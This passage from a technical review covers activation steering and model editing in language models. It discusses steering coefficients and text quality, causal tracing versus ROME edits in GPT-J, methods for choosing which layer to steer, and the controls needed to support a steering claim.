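A steering coefficient of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they ever got, with almost no loss of quality. Beyond 1, the summaries became no simpler, but fluency fell steeply. Steering toward toxicity was much harder, because the coefficients that produced it also ruined the text.

As the steering coefficient rose, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, then repeated related words in loops. With a vector for positive sentiment, for example, they added good news that wasn't in the article. The invented facts are probably more dangerous in summaries than the loops, since the text can still read well. They were more common with sentiment vectors than with readability vectors. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their output degraded.

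Prompting hardly affected quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models, but its control improved more with model size, and in larger models the two were about equal. Combining the two gave the most control. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering coefficient of 0.5 in either direction with a matching prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5 or −0.5, while steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 for a similar shift. At the same coefficient, the combination reduced quality more than steering alone, so its advantage comes from needing a smaller coefficient.

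All four properties are general and can be named in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that steering can supply a missing fact. The English-summary anchor would have to do that to make a Korean summary more accurate. The source texts were also all in English.

Both evaluations used ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) instead searched for small changes, such as synonyms and typos, that would make steering fail on yes-or-no questions. In the worst case, the share of questions on which the steering vector pushed the answer in the intended direction fell by 64 percentage points. Such changes to the texts used to build the vector also moved the automatically selected layer by up to 20 positions.

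### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the place where a model stores or computes something is the right place to intervene. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, had learned.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured what share of the lost probability returned. A large share suggests that those layers hold information about the fact.

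Next, Hase and colleagues edited the facts with ROME, a method that alters one MLP's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by

$$\text{success} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}}}{1 - p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

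However, edits had an average success of over 96% at every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and the choice of layer probably explains so much of it mainly because edits at the last layer failed. The practical conclusion still holds, since there is little need to locate a fact if one can overwrite it at almost any layer.

Hase and colleagues also tried an edit that, like tracing, restores the right answer to a noised prompt. Its success did depend on the tracing effect, but it depended much more on the choice of layer.

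### From editing weights to steering

Like editing, steering can override what a model has computed without acting where the model computed it. A strong enough signal elsewhere in the residual stream may work just as well, so finding a task at one layer doesn't prove that it is the best layer to steer.

The two cases differ, however, because tracing changes activations and editing changes weights, whereas patching and steering both write a vector into the hidden state. This similarity fits the close match between the best layers for patching and steering in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, mentioned earlier.

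Hase and colleagues also asked whether tracing predicts how well an edit works for each individual fact. But a steering vector usually averages over many examples and goes into the same layer for every input, so only the average location needs to be right. Steering is also often much more sensitive to the choice of layer than their edits, which worked at nearly every layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) tested steering on Llama-8B-Instruct and found that it had little effect in early layers and improved the result at layer 15, but at some other layers made the result worse than no steering.

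The most direct test of the difference between steering and editing comes from models that generate audio. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) used patching to find the layers to target. Restricting difference-of-means steering to these layers, instead of steering all layers, raised one overall measure of its effect by about 40%. The same restriction lowered that measure by 21 to 25% for a method that changes weights. This suggests that patching is a better guide to where to steer than to where to edit, at least in these models. But the comparison was with steering all layers, so another small set might have worked as well.

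By contrast, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, worked better at layer 33 than at layer 50, where an autoencoder had learned the features used for steering. The researchers suspect that an earlier intervention leaves more layers to process the change, and perhaps to correct it. They also acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing the results could bias their findings. If their explanation is right, it would be a reason not to steer as late as Ryu and colleagues did.

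### Better layers, adaptive vectors and single heads

One reply to the failures is that experimenters often steer the wrong layer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) argues that tests at a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when another layer would work well. It proposes measuring beforehand how far the examples agree on a direction. If $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states for the $i$-th pair of contrasting prompts, scaled to length one, the agreement at layer $l$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

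$$A_l = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_i \cdot d_j$$

This measure tracked the layers where steering worked. But a poor choice of layer can't explain the failures of function vectors and task vectors, because Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how much a prompt that asks for a trait changes the hidden states at each layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen to steer was the last one with a large change or the one after it. This is encouraging evidence that such measurements can help choose the layer to steer, though they locate where an instruction takes effect, not where the model produces its answer.

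The accuracy of such rules varies between models. LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, scores each layer by how well it separates positive from negative examples and how consistently the pairs differ. Le and Le compared its choices with the results of testing every layer on unaltered inputs. In Llama 3.2 3B, it chose a layer within one of the best for all four steering methods and the three traits in their main results, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B it was sometimes more than 20 layers off.

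A vector can also adapt to the input. Braun and colleagues tried this by steering only when the current hidden state, $h$, was not yet far enough in the intended direction. With $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ as the average states for positive and negative examples, its position is

$$s = \frac{(h-\mu^-)\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)}{\|\mu^+-\mu^-\|^2}$$

The average negative example has $s = 0$ and the average positive one $s = 1$, and steering stops when $s$ exceeds 1. This stopping rule reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control. To show that the rule is better than steering less, one would have to compare it with a lower coefficient that gives the same control. Adapting to the input doesn't guarantee robustness. ODESteer, which computes a different push for each hidden state, was no more reliable against Le and Le's rewordings than the fixed vectors.

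Steering individual heads avoids having to choose one layer. Lasnier and colleagues put each vector back at the head it came from, whereas a function vector is the sum of outputs from heads in different layers, added at one layer. However, Da Silva and colleagues' results suggest that the number of heads a task needs may differ greatly between models.

### Controls for a steering claim

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, carefully tested steering on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer on one set of questions, then chose the coefficient that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three general benchmarks by more than a fixed limit. He then tested both choices unchanged on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour while staying within a limit of one percentage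 point, and 72.7% did with a limit of three points.

Together with the other evaluations, this suggests five controls:

- A random vector of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Raj also used vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The second kind matters because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. The intended vectors did substantially better than all three controls.
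- Steering other layers shows whether the located layer is special. The strength should be comparable, because the typical size of hidden states, $r_l$, changes with depth. Raj therefore reports the relative strength $\eta = |\alpha|\,\|v\| / r_l$. At equal $\eta$, a located layer should do better than other layers, not merely better than no steering.
- A prompt baseline shows whether simply asking for the change would have worked. For large models in particular, Braun and colleagues' results make this a demanding comparison.
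- A separate quality measure shows what the change costs. For summaries, it should cover repetition and faithfulness to the source across a range of coefficients. General benchmarks aren't enough, since some settings that passed Raj's limits still damaged abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.
- Tests on several models, with new inputs and settings fixed in advance, show whether the result generalises. DoLa's gain on FACTOR in Llama 7B would have looked convincing by itself.
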